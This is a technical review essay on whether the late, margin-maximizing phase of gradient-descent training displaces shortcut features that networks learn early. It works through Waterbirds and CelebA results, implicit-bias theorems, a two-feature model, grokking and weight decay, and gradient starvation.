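# Whether late margin maximization displaces shortcut features learned early in training

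## Shortcut features, margins and the late phase of training

A shortcut feature, which many papers call a spurious feature, predicts the label in a neural network's training data but does not predict it reliably elsewhere. The core feature determines the label wherever people use the network. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that lower the error, and it often teaches a network the shortcut first. Training then usually continues well after the network classifies every training example correctly. Mathematicians know that, for simple models, this late phase moves the weights toward a solution with a large margin, which is roughly how far the hardest training examples are from being misclassified. The effect of this phase on a shortcut the network has already learned is much less settled.

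The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset of composite photographs that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a classifier can label 95% of the images correctly using the background (the shortcut feature) instead of the bird (the core feature).

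A training example on which the shortcut points to the wrong label is a counterexample. The counterexamples together form the minority group, and their share of the training set is the minority share, p. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, list the group sizes:

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
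| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

That makes 240 counterexamples among 4,795 images, or p = 0.05.

Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a common image network, pretrained on other images, and trained it on Waterbirds for 300 passes through the data. It ended up classifying every training image correctly. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by dividing the test images by label and shortcut, of which Waterbirds has four. The average is much higher because it weights the groups by their share of the training data, where counterexamples are rare. The same paper reports a similar gap on CelebA, a collection of natural images of celebrity faces, where the task is to classify hair as blond or dark. Gender is the shortcut, since only 1,387 of the 162,770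 training images show blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

Newer figures for Waterbirds are higher, but a gap remains. Roder and Schweighofer measured a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and 33.4% after they removed the counterexamples from the training set. They also measured 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model that was not trained on the task and was prompted to ignore the background.

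So a network can fit all the training data, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and still rely on the background. If training continues, the drift toward a larger margin might displace the shortcut, so that the bird determines the prediction when bird and background disagree. It might leave the shortcut in place, because a feature learned early makes the loss small and so removes the gradient that would have taught the network other features (gradient starvation). Or it might strengthen the shortcut, if the solution with the largest margin also relies on the background. Researchers have argued for all three outcomes, in some cases with proofs. The proofs do not contradict one another, since they assume different data.

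### Why the weights keep growing

Take a task with two labels, +1 and −1. The network outputs one raw score, the logit, whose sign is the predicted label; the formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) turns it into a probability for the label +1. The margin m of an example is its label times its logit. It is positive when the prediction is right, negative when it is wrong, and large when the prediction is right with room to spare. Training lowers the average of the logistic loss (with more than two classes, its generalization is the cross-entropy loss):

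loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

The loss falls from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and about 0.00005 at a margin of 10, but it never reaches zero.

Suppose that the model is linear, meaning that the logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, and that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. Doubling such weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every example. This can be repeated indefinitely, so no finite weights minimize the loss. Gradient descent therefore keeps lowering the loss by growing the weights without bound, even after training accuracy has reached 100%.

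Deep networks behave similarly in practice. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) trained an image network for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Training error was 0% at pass 2,000. Between then and pass 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.0001 to 0.00003, while the size of the weights rose from 25.9 to 27.54. The error on held-out images fell from 9.1% at pass 400 to 8.92% at pass 2,000, then barely changed, reaching 8.9% at pass 4,000.

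Doubling every weight of a linear model doesn't change its predictions, because every logit keeps its sign. Predictions change only when the direction of the weights changes, so theorists work with the normalized margin, which is the margin divided by the size of the weights. For a linear model, the smallest normalized margin over the training set is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. The max-margin solution, also known as the support vector machine, is the direction that makes this distance as large as possible.

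### Where the weights go, and how slowly

Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss finds this direction without anyone asking it to. For any linearly separable dataset, any starting point and any sufficiently small step size, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the max-margin vector, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, and in the exceptional ones it grows no faster than log log t. Since the ŵ term grows as log t, it eventually becomes much larger than the remainder.

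When margins are large, the gradient from an example with margin m is close to e^(−m), so an example with margin 5 contributes about 150 times as much as one with margin 10. As the weights grow, the differences between margins grow too, and eventually only the examples with the smallest margins still move the weights. Their combined gradient points toward the max-margin solution. If a model relies on a shortcut, these examples will tend to be counterexamples to the shortcut, which is why people hoped the late phase might help.

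The direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ at a rate of only about 1/log t, while the loss falls much faster, like 1/t. Halving the remaining error in direction requires squaring the number of steps, so a run that has taken a thousand steps needs a million in total to halve the error and a trillion to halve it again. The term ρ(t) retains the effects of early training, including any head start the shortcut had. These effects become negligible in the limit, but that may take a very long time.

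This rate describes the final approach to the max-margin direction. In *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, Bao (2026) proved that the weights partially align with it early in training. With inputs scaled to length at most 1 and a best achievable margin of γ, the guarantee covers alignment up to a cosine of about γ between the weights and the max-margin direction, or √γ for some favorable datasets. But partial alignment may be of little use against a shortcut, as the example below illustrates.

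The known result for deep networks is weaker. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks in which multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, as in ReLU networks without bias terms. They proved that once the loss is small enough, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases, and that any direction the weights converge to is a stationary point of the margin maximization problem. A stationary point need not be the global optimum, so the weights can converge to a direction with less than the largest possible margin.

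### A two-feature example

Most of the disagreement about shortcuts fits into a model with two inputs. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, used a version with several hundred additional inputs of pure noise. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, had earlier studied it without the noise, and that is the version to start from. The input is

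x = (B × z, y)

where y is the label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and z is a shortcut that equals y except on a share p of the examples, where it equals −y. The second input is the core feature, and it is perfect: it simply is the label. The number B sets how loud the shortcut is. Puli and colleagues took B = 10 and p = 0.1.

The linear model has weight v on the shortcut input and weight u on the core input. The shortcut contributes s = Bv to the logit and the core feature contributes c = u, each positive when it favors the label its feature indicates. The margin is c + s on an example where the two features agree and c − s on a counterexample, where they disagree.

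Let the step size shrink so that training runs in continuous time, where t counts steps multiplied by step size, and write g(m) = 1/(1 + e^m) for the steepness of the logistic loss at margin m. Gradient descent on the average loss gives

ds/dt = B² × [(1 − p) g(c + s) − p g(c − s)]

dc/dt = (1 − p) g(c + s) + p g(c − s)

Start with both weights at zero. Every margin is then 0 and every g equals one half, so

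ds/dt = 100 × ½ × (0.9 − 0.1) = 40

dc/dt = ½ × (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.5

The shortcut's contribution initially grows 80 times as fast as the core feature's, even though the core feature is always right and the shortcut is wrong on one example in ten. The shortcut input is ten times larger, which makes the gradient on its weight ten times larger and also makes each unit of that weight move the logit ten times as far. The counterexamples reduce this hundredfold advantage only by the factor 1 − 2p, where p is the fraction of examples on which the shortcut is wrong. Halving p from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the shortcut's starting speed from 40 to 45, and doubling it to 0.2 lowers the speed to 30.

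In a numerical solution of the two equations, the shortcut contributes about 2 to the logit at t = 0.2, and the core feature contributes about 0.05. The model correctly classifies the 90% of examples where the features agree and misclassifies every counterexample, with a margin of nearly −2. After that, the shortcut's contribution almost stops growing.

The same head start appears in richer settings than a linear model with a large B. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition of the same form for networks whose training is close to linear: the shortcut grows faster at first if its strength, discounted for the examples on which it fails, exceeds the strength of the core feature. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) dropped the near-linearity. Their two-layer ReLU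 network has to learn whether two inputs differ, which neither input reveals alone, while a third input serves as a shortcut. They proved that the network learns the shortcut first and that the shortcut's weight grows exponentially fast. The shortcut input is no larger in scale than the others, only simpler, and the tendency of gradient training to rely on the simplest feature that fits is called simplicity bias.

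The model in the stripped-down example has only two inputs, so it can get a counterexample right only by making c larger than s. It therefore cannot reach 100% training accuracy until the core feature has overtaken the shortcut. Real networks can also fit counterexamples by memorizing them. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations (2020)* reports a synthetic experiment in which models with far more parameters than they needed fitted all the training data but got about 55% of the worst group wrong at test time, compared with 28.5% for the best of the smaller models. The paper's explanation is that the large models used the shortcut for the majority and memorized the minority. A linear model can do the same in Puli and colleagues' version of the example, because the noise inputs give each training example a few hundred random numbers, which are enough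 to identify it. A network that has memorized its counterexamples enters the late phase with s still larger than c.

### Displacement, entrenchment and strengthening

Displacement means that the core feature comes to determine the prediction when it disagrees with the shortcut feature. In the example, this is the condition c > s, which must hold on new counterexamples, where memorization doesn't help. Displacement can happen in two ways that are easy to confuse.

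A shortcut is *outgrown* when its contribution remains but the core feature outweighs it, and *unlearned* when its contribution falls toward zero. Because the weights grow without limit, the ratio s/c can shrink toward zero while s stays constant. Nagarajan and colleagues tracked the shortcut weight as a fraction of the norm of the whole weight vector, which is the right way to measure the direction the weights converge to. But that fraction can go to zero even if the model has unlearned nothing. In the theorem's terms, a shortcut with no component in ŵ can persist indefinitely in the remainder ρ(t).

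When the shortcut feature has a large scale, even outgrowing it requires the weights to lie close to the core feature's axis. With B = 10, c > s requires u to exceed ten times v, which puts the weight vector within 6 degrees of that axis. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the same axis is the max-margin direction for these four points. Applied to the same data, Bao's early alignment guarantee has γ of about 0.1 and ensures alignment only to within roughly 84 degrees. A model can therefore have made much progress toward the max-margin solution by the usual measures and still follow the shortcut whenever the features disagree.

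Entrenchment is the opposite outcome, in which the shortcut continues to determine the predictions in those cases however long training lasts. This can happen even if the ratio s/c falls throughout, as long as it levels off above 1. Strengthening means that the late phase itself raises the shortcut's contribution relative to the core feature's. A strengthened shortcut usually ends up entrenched too, but the remedies differ, because stopping training earlier would help only if the late phase was strengthening the shortcut.

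Worst-group accuracy can show that displacement has happened but not which kind, because a model with c = 3 and s = 1 and a model with c = 3 and s = 0 both classify counterexamples correctly. The difference appears when the shortcut input is larger than it ever was in training. If it is four times as large, the first model's margin on a counterexample drops from 2 to −1, while the second model's stays at 3. In the two-feature model, the gap between the two groups' margins equals 2s, so it measures the remaining shortcut directly. In a deep network, the internal features have to be examined. LaBonte and Muthukumar examined those of their network in the case where p stays fixed as the number of inputs grows, and found preliminary evidence that it eventually learns the core feature and keeps the shortcut, each in a separate set of neurons.

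## The case that late training displaces the shortcut

The best argument for displacement fits in a few lines. Take the two-feature example, with some counterexamples in the training data and no inputs besides the shortcut and the core feature. The margins are c + s on the majority and c − s on the counterexamples, so the max-margin weights solve

minimize u² + v² subject to c + s ≥ 1 and c − s ≥ 1

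with c = u and s = Bv. Adding the two conditions gives c ≥ 1, so the core weight u has to be at least 1 whatever the shortcut weight is. At u = 1, the first condition requires s ≥ 0 and the second requires s ≤ 0. The solution is therefore u = 1 and v = 0, with no weight on the shortcut at all.

The answer does not depend on p or B. One counterexample in a million has the same effect as one in ten, because the conditions apply to each example separately, regardless of how many others are like it. Increasing the shortcut's magnitude makes no difference either. By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, learning the shortcut first cannot matter in the limit. None of this requires knowing which feature is the shortcut or which examples contradict it.

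The argument needs counterexamples. Without them, the only constraint is c + s ≥ 1, and at B = 10 the minimum-norm solution puts a weight of about 0.1 on the shortcut and 0.01 on the core feature. The argument also assumes that the model can fit the counterexamples only by using the core feature, which is false if it can use noise inputs to memorize them.

### The shortcut's contribution halves and then stays

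The limit says little about what the shortcut does during training, but the two equations for ds/dt and dc/dt do. With B = 10 the shortcut's contribution s adjusts much faster than the core feature's contribution c, so s stays close to whatever value is best for the current c. At that value the two terms in ds/dt cancel:

(1 − p) g(c + s) = p g(c − s)

The left side is the majority's upward pull on s, and the right side is the counterexamples' downward pull. While c is zero, the solution is s = ln((1 − p)/p), or 2.20 at p = 0.1. A logit of 2.20 corresponds to a probability of 90%, the right confidence for a model that can use only the shortcut.

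When c is large, g(m) is close to e^(−m), and c drops out of the equation. What remains is (1 − p)e^(−s) = p e^s, so

s = ½ ln((1 − p)/p)

This is exactly half the earlier value, or 1.10 at p = 0.1. At that point each counterexample has a margin 2.20 lower than a majority example, so it pulls nine times as hard, which makes up for being nine times as rare. Solving the equation for values in between, at p = 0.1, gives:

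| Core contribution c | Best shortcut contribution s | Margin on a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | −2.20 |
| 1 | 1.57 | −0.57 |
| 1.42 | 1.42 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 3.89 |

The core feature's contribution, c, overtakes the shortcut's, s, at about t = 10 in the continuous time of the equations, when both equal 1.42. The shortcut was already contributing about 2 at t = 0.2, some fifty times earlier. After the crossing, c grows roughly as ln(0.6t), reaching about 6.4 at t = 1,000 and 13.3 at t = 1,000,000, while s settles at 1.10.

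So late training increases the core feature's weight relative to the shortcut's, but it never removes the shortcut, whose weight v stays at about 0.11 however long training continues. At t = 1,000, the shortcut input would have to be about six times as large as in training to outweigh the core feature. Training a thousand times longer, to t = 1,000,000, roughly doubles that threshold to about twelve times.

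In this example, the core feature overtakes the shortcut before the late phase begins, which limits the example's value as evidence about that phase. The model misclassifies every counterexample until c overtakes s, so ordinary training error drives the change. Margin maximization then widens the core feature's existing lead. For the late phase itself to displace a shortcut, a network must first fit its counterexamples some other way, then switch to a better solution while training accuracy stays at 100%.

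### Grokking as a model of a late switch

Networks sometimes make such a switch. In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic tasks and found that test accuracy could stay near chance long after training accuracy had reached 100%, then rise abruptly to near 100%. They called this grokking. A common test task is modular addition, in which the network sees the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number, the modulus, for some pairs of a and b and has to work out the rest.

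Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that a sharp late switch occurs in a broad class of networks. They studied smooth networks whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights, as in Lyu and Li's theorem. They also assumed a large initialization, where an ordinary set of starting weights is multiplied by a big number α, and a small amount of weight decay. Weight decay is a penalty of strength λ on the squared size of the weights, which shrinks them slightly at every step.

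When a network's weights are very large, a tiny change in their direction changes the output a lot, so the network can fit the training data while the direction of its weights barely changes. During this period, which theorists call the kernel regime, the network behaves like a linear model on a fixed set of features determined by its starting weights. It finds the max-margin solution for those features, even though they may be poor features for the task.

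Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to e^(−λt). After a time of about (1/λ) log α, which doubles if the weight decay is halved, the weights are down to an ordinary size, and tiny changes in their direction are no longer enough to fit the data. The network then has to change its features, and its weights approach a stationary point of the margin maximization problem for the whole network. For large α the switch is sharp. The network still computes the kernel solution just before (1/λ) log α, and is close to that stationary point only slightly later.

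In their motivating experiment, Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97, using 40% of all pairs. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps while test accuracy stayed near chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% after roughly ten times as many steps. Larger starting weights and weaker weight decay each delayed the jump.

A second experiment is closer to the problem of choosing between features. It uses a "diagonal" linear network, in which the weight on input k is u_k² − v_k² for two trainable numbers u_k and v_k. This network can compute the same functions as an ordinary linear model, but the size of its trainable numbers relates differently to the size of the input weights. In the kernel regime, early in training, it finds the solution with the largest margin relative to the sum of squared input weights. The late phase favors the largest margin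 relative to the sum of their absolute values, which favors solutions that rely on a few inputs over those that spread weight over many. Lyu and colleagues gave the network 256 examples with 100,000 inputs each, of which only three determined the label. The early solution fitted the training data but failed on new data, while the late one reached 100% test accuracy.

Lyu and colleagues then reversed the task. They drew 32 examples from two clouds of points separated by a wide gap, along a direction that combined many inputs. Early in training, the network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, but after much longer training its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance. They named this misgrokking. In both experiments the late phase did what the theory predicts, and whether that improved test accuracy depended on whether the true rule had a large margin relative to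 the size of the network's weights.

Their theorem isn't about shortcuts, and grokking only partly resembles shortcut learning. A network that has memorized sums gets almost every new sum wrong, while one that relies on the background in Waterbirds gets most new images right. But shortcut learning could still involve a late switch between two solutions that both fit the training data, as grokking does. If the core feature gives the larger margin, it could displace a shortcut that had long seemed entrenched, with no earlier change in training accuracy.

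The delay without weight decay is far longer. When Lyu and colleagues set the decay to zero on modular addition, the network still reached 100% test accuracy, but only gradually, as the continuous training time rose from about 10^100 to about 10^10,000. They could simulate such times only by increasing the learning rate as the loss fell. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) had shown that, for linear models with the exponential loss, such step sizes speed up convergence to the max-margin solution from a rate of 1/log t to log t/√t. With a fixed step size, though, margin maximization alone is far too slow to matter in this setting, and weight decay makes the switch happen within a realistic run.

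The required delay depends on the model. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes a simple model with a planted core feature and nuisance inputs, and derives how long grokking takes without weight decay. It also describes an incomplete switch, in which the weight on the core feature is close to its ideal value but leftover weight on the nuisance inputs still delays or prevents good test accuracy. The two-feature example showed the same difference between outgrowing and unlearning, but here the leftover weight is large enough to cause errors.

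### Weight decay as a way off the shortcut

If weight decay drives the switch in grokking, it might also drive networks away from shortcuts, but the two-feature example gives some reason to doubt this. Here weight decay adds a penalty of (λ/2)(u² + v²) to the average loss, again with B = 10 and p = 0.1. When the decay is weak enough for c to reach 5, it lowers the shortcut's contribution by less than 1%, because a loud shortcut needs a weight of only 0.11, which adds little to the penalty. When λ is above about 0.07, decay holds c below s even at the optimum, and the model follows the shortcut on every counterexample however long it trains.

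Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, argue that deep networks behave differently. They assume that at least two kinds of solution fit the training data: a shortcut solution with large weights, which training finds first, and a "structured" solution with smaller weights, which uses the real features. Weight decay then moves the network slowly from the first to the second. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, the delay is proportional to

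log(V_shortcut / V_structured) / (ηλ)

where each V is the squared norm of the weights, that is, the sum of their squares. The reasoning is that once the loss is near zero its gradient vanishes, and only decay still moves the weights. Each step multiplies them by a factor slightly below 1, so the time to get from one norm to the other is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio. With a learning rate of 0.001, a decay of 0.1 and a tenfold ratio, the delay would be on the order of 20,000 steps. The account predicts three regimes: under weak decay the shortcut persists, under intermediate decay the network leaves it after a delay, and under strong decay the network fails to learn properly.

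The derivation gives the time the norm takes to fall, but a smaller norm doesn't imply a different solution. In a ReLU network without bias terms, shrinking every weight by the same factor leaves every predicted class unchanged. The theory needs a further mechanism, such as the one Lyu and colleagues described, to connect a smaller norm to a change of features, and the proof doesn't include one. The starting point is also a problem, because cross-entropy loss never reaches zero at finite weights. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) gives a more careful version of the same two-stage picture, in which a network first fits the data and then slowly reduces its norm while keeping the fit. But it covers regression with bounded weights, and notes that in classification the set of perfect solutions lies "at infinity".

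Truong and Truong also contradict themselves about which solution has the larger norm. Their definition gives the shortcut solution the larger norm, on the grounds that it concentrates big weights in a few directions. But when they explain why training reaches the shortcut first, they write that the shortcut solution has the lower norm and is therefore closer to the small starting weights. They repeat this claim when they extend the theory to language models. One of the two arguments must fail, because weight decay would push the network toward the shortcut if the shortcut had the lower norm. In the two-feature example, a margin of 1 on the majority does take less weight on the shortcut (0.1) than on the core feature (1). A shortcut solution needs a large norm only when it also has to fit the counterexamples.

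### Testing the account on its own data

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs with a colored border added to each. Each of the ten classes had its own color, and 95% of training images had the right one, so p = 0.05. Truong and Truong trained a small six-layer network for 200 passes at seven strengths of weight decay, then measured accuracy on images without borders:

| Weight decay | Fall in squared norm from its peak | Accuracy without borders |
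|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | under 1% | 58–69% |
| 0.05 to 0.3 | up to 21.6% | 55–58% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 42–64% | 26–44% |

Accuracy is highest in the top row, where the shortcut should have persisted, although the account predicts the peak in the middle row. The caption of the paper's plot also puts the peak at intermediate decay, which doesn't match the results. The predicted delay law failed too, since delays should have been proportional to 1/λ but the paper reports a correlation of −0.43.

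Truong and Truong then varied the share of counterexamples at a fixed decay of 0.1. Accuracy without borders was 78.2% at p = 0.5, 74.8% at p = 0.2, 58.5% at p = 0.05, and 10.2% (chance) when every border had the right color. This partly fits the max-margin argument, because the network learned nothing useful about the objects without counterexamples. But under that argument, the final solution should not depend on p as long as any counterexamples remain, and accuracy still varied greatly with p after 200 passes.

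None of this directly measures displacement. Images without a border lack the shortcut, whereas displacement concerns images whose border indicates the wrong class. A network could classify borderless images well and still follow a misleading border. The paper reports only one "shortcut reliance" score for each of the four settings above (0.4, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0), so it does not show reliance falling over time in any run. Truong and Truong infer the transition from the norm, which in many runs rises to a peak and then declines.

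Their comparison of normalization methods, which rescale a network's internal signals during training, shows that the norm is a poor guide to the transition. They trained versions of ResNet-18, a larger image network, with one random seed each at a decay of 0.1 and p = 0.05. With batch normalization, the squared norm fell by 66% and accuracy without borders was 78.1%. With group normalization, the norm fell by 67% but accuracy was only 50.5%, lower than the 69.8% of the same network with no normalization. They conclude that a shrinking norm is necessary but not sufficient for the transition. It is doubtful that it is even necessary, because in their run with batch normalization and a decay of 0.01, the norm fell by only 4% and accuracy was 73.9%.

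The best support for the account comes from the same ResNet-18 runs, where the intermediate weight decay gave the highest accuracy, as predicted. At weight decays of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0, accuracy was 60.0%, 69.8% and 49.5% without normalization and 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7% with batch normalization. But moderate weight decay often improves accuracy for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, and these runs include no measurement that would separate the two explanations.

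The results on benchmarks with natural shortcuts are less favorable. On Waterbirds, Truong and Truong trained their small network from scratch at six strengths of weight decay from 0.0001 to 1.0. Worst-group accuracy was between 7% and 9% at all six, even though the norm fell by 56% at the strongest. The ordinary pretrained ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues used reached 60.0%, so the small network may never have learned to recognize the birds, in which case it had no core feature to switch to.

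The CelebA experiment used smiling as the label and blond hair as the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1% at the weakest weight decay, 88.0% at the intermediate one and 87.0% at the strongest. Average accuracy was about 90 to 91% throughout, so the models relied little on the shortcut, and stronger weight decay did not reduce that reliance. The paper presents this ordering as a confirmed prediction, even though the three-regime theory would predict that intermediate decay works best.

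Truong and Truong explain both results by saying that the shortcut and the real features are too entangled in these datasets for their norms to differ cleanly. That may be true, but they leave predicting norm ratios from a task to future work. Until someone can make that prediction, the theory can explain a failure only after training.

### Is the weight norm the driver at all?

Researchers disagree about the role of the weight norm even in grokking, where late switches are easy to produce. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) supports a norm threshold. It found that five networks of equal width, with different activation functions and depths, generalized at nearly the same average weight size, although weight decay brought them there at different speeds. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal link between norm and delayed generalization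 unclear.

Truong Xuan Khanh, first author on the norm-hierarchy paper, tested that link in several later experiments. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on modular addition and rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The main range tested ran from 15% below to 15% above the norm at which unconstrained networks generalize. The networks generalized at every value in it, which rules out a threshold in that range, but each additional 10% in the norm roughly doubled the time they took. Truong and colleagues also cite evidence against a universal rule, including Golechha's finding that networks can grok on images and film reviews without weight decay, while their norm is rising.

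The norm acts mostly through the size of the logits. Larger weights produce larger logits, and Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the two by dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss. For addition modulo 59, holding the norm 15% higher raised the time to generalization from 3,675 steps to 12,600. Returning the logits to their earlier size while keeping the norm high removed 83% of the added delay, and 89% for modulus 97. The time the network took to memorize the training set hardly changed.

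Large logits shrink the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The late phase raises the logits without limit, so it weakens the gradient that would have to drive a switch from the shortcut to the core feature, while also steering toward larger margins. In the two-feature example, the core contribution slows to logarithmic growth for the same reason. Weight decay helps by keeping the logits from growing too far. With a squared-error loss, which fixes the size of the outputs, Truong found that the norm had a smaller effect and could not explain that effect through the logits.

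Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the cause in the network's features. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, they measured how evenly a network's internal activity spreads over the available directions. In ten runs, the activity concentrated into fewer directions about 1,000 steps before the network generalized. When they disrupted this concentration while keeping the norm on its usual path, the network generalized about 8,300 steps later on average. Concentration alone isn't enough, since it also occurred in simpler networks that never generalized.

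Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, intervened on the features more directly. Howe trained small transformers on modular addition with an additional loss that pulled together the internal representations of chosen groups of examples. When the groups shared the correct sum, 22 of 30 runs generalized within 50,000 passes. When they shared the difference a − b, which is the wrong answer but calls for the same kind of periodic features, 14 of 15 did. With random groups, none of 20 did. Howe then imposed the norm trajectories from the correct-sum runs on ordinary training without the additional loss, and none of those 15 runs generalized. In these experiments the features determined whether the models generalized, though the norm still affected how soon. Combining the correct groups with a low, fixed norm made generalization a median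 of 8.6 times faster than in ordinary training.

For a shortcut, this would mean that weight decay can't create core features, though it can speed up a network's move toward ones already within reach. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) found that in several grokking tasks the useful features improve gradually throughout the apparent plateau, while the final layer, which learns faster, stays fitted to the training examples. They also traced one well-known case of grokking on handwritten digits to an unusual training setup that first damaged the network's features, so not every late jump in accuracy reflects the discovery of a better solution.

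*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) proposes how weight decay could cause feature learning. With a squared-error loss, decay keeps the network from fitting the labels exactly. The remaining error is proportionally largest in the parts of the task that the current features represent worst, and it keeps changing the features after training accuracy reaches 100%. The delay is then proportional to 1/(ηλ), which the paper confirms on a grid of several thousand networks. If the decay is too strong, the useful features never become strong enough. But the paper also cites proofs that linear models with *fixed* features show the same 1/(ηλ) timing. So even if the borders on CIFAR-10 had produced the delays that Truong and Truong predicted, the timing alone would not have shown that the network had replaced one feature with another.

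Weight decay may not be the main control in every setting. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the delay to barriers between solutions, which a network crosses with the help of random noise from training on small batches. In that account, the waiting time grows exponentially with the batch size divided by the learning rate. Too little noise could then keep a network at its first solution for a very long time.

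## The case that early-learned shortcuts stay in place

A network can keep relying on a shortcut even when no barrier prevents it from changing. The main argument for this is gradient starvation, in which the shortcut makes the loss so small that training becomes very slow before the network has learned the core feature.

### How starvation works

Each example's gradient is proportional to g(m), the steepness of the loss at its margin m. This steepness equals the probability the model assigns to the wrong label, so it falls to 0.01 when the model gives the right label a probability of 99%, and to 0.0001 at 99.99%.

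When a network that has already learned to associate water with waterbirds trains on a photo of a waterbird on water, g(m) multiplies the whole gradient. It therefore shrinks the part that would have taught the network what waterbirds look like, along with the part about the water.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analyzed a two-layer ReLU network and a class in which every example contains a common feature, but only a fraction f also contain a rare one. Both features are perfectly reliable, since neither occurs in the other class. They proved that the rare feature's contribution to the logit stays below f times the common feature's if it starts below that level. With f = 0.1, a network that is 99.99% confident about an example containing only the common feature gets a logit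 of 9.2 from that feature and at most 0.92 from the rare one, so it is at most 72% confident about an example containing only the rare feature.

Rarity alone would produce a much smaller gap. In a linear model, if a feature occurs in a tenth of the examples and has no competitor, its logit lags behind that of a universal feature by only ln 10, or 2.3. At the same point in training, its logit would be about 6.9, which corresponds to 99.9% confidence. Most of the gap arises because the model already uses the common feature to fit the examples that contain both.

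Tachet des Combes and colleagues made the dog pictures in a cats-and-dogs dataset brighter and the cat pictures darker, then trained a standard deep network on them. The network reached 100% accuracy on new pictures altered in the same way, but only 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. It had relied on brightness rather than on the animals themselves. The experiment doesn't show that starvation was the reason.

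### Starvation at the end of training

The bound above describes a network at some moment during training. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, asked what remains of the effect at the end. They worked with a linearized network, meaning a very wide one in the kernel regime. Let M be a matrix with one row per training example, holding the derivatives of that example's margin with respect to every weight. Its singular value decomposition is

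M = U S Vᵀ

The paper defines features as the columns of V, which are directions in weight space. The diagonal of S holds the strength s of each feature. The columns of U hold the amount of each feature in each example, which is positive where the feature favors the right label. The network's response z to a feature is the sum of the examples' margins, each multiplied by the amount of the feature in that example.

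In the case they solved, there are two examples and two features, and a small number δ describes the overlap:

| | Amount of strong feature | Amount of weak feature |
|---|---|---|
| Example A | √(1 − δ²) | −δ |
| Example B | δ | √(1 − δ²) |

The network minimizes the logistic loss plus weight decay. Writing z* for the response at the minimum, the theorem is

dz*(weak) / ds²(strong) < 0

Making the strong feature stronger lowers the network's final response to the weak one, because the strong feature then supplies more of Example B's margin and leaves less gradient for the weak feature.

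The theorem describes the minimum, so it concerns a lasting effect, but it doesn't address early learning. A linear model with weight decay has only one minimum, and gradient descent gets there from any starting point, so a network that had somehow learned the weak feature first would end up in the same place. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) makes the related point that the paper containing the theorem doesn't explicitly show gradients diminishing during training. The theorem's assumptions are also narrow (a linearized network, two classes, two weakly overlapping features), and singular directions need not correspond to anything like a bird or a background.

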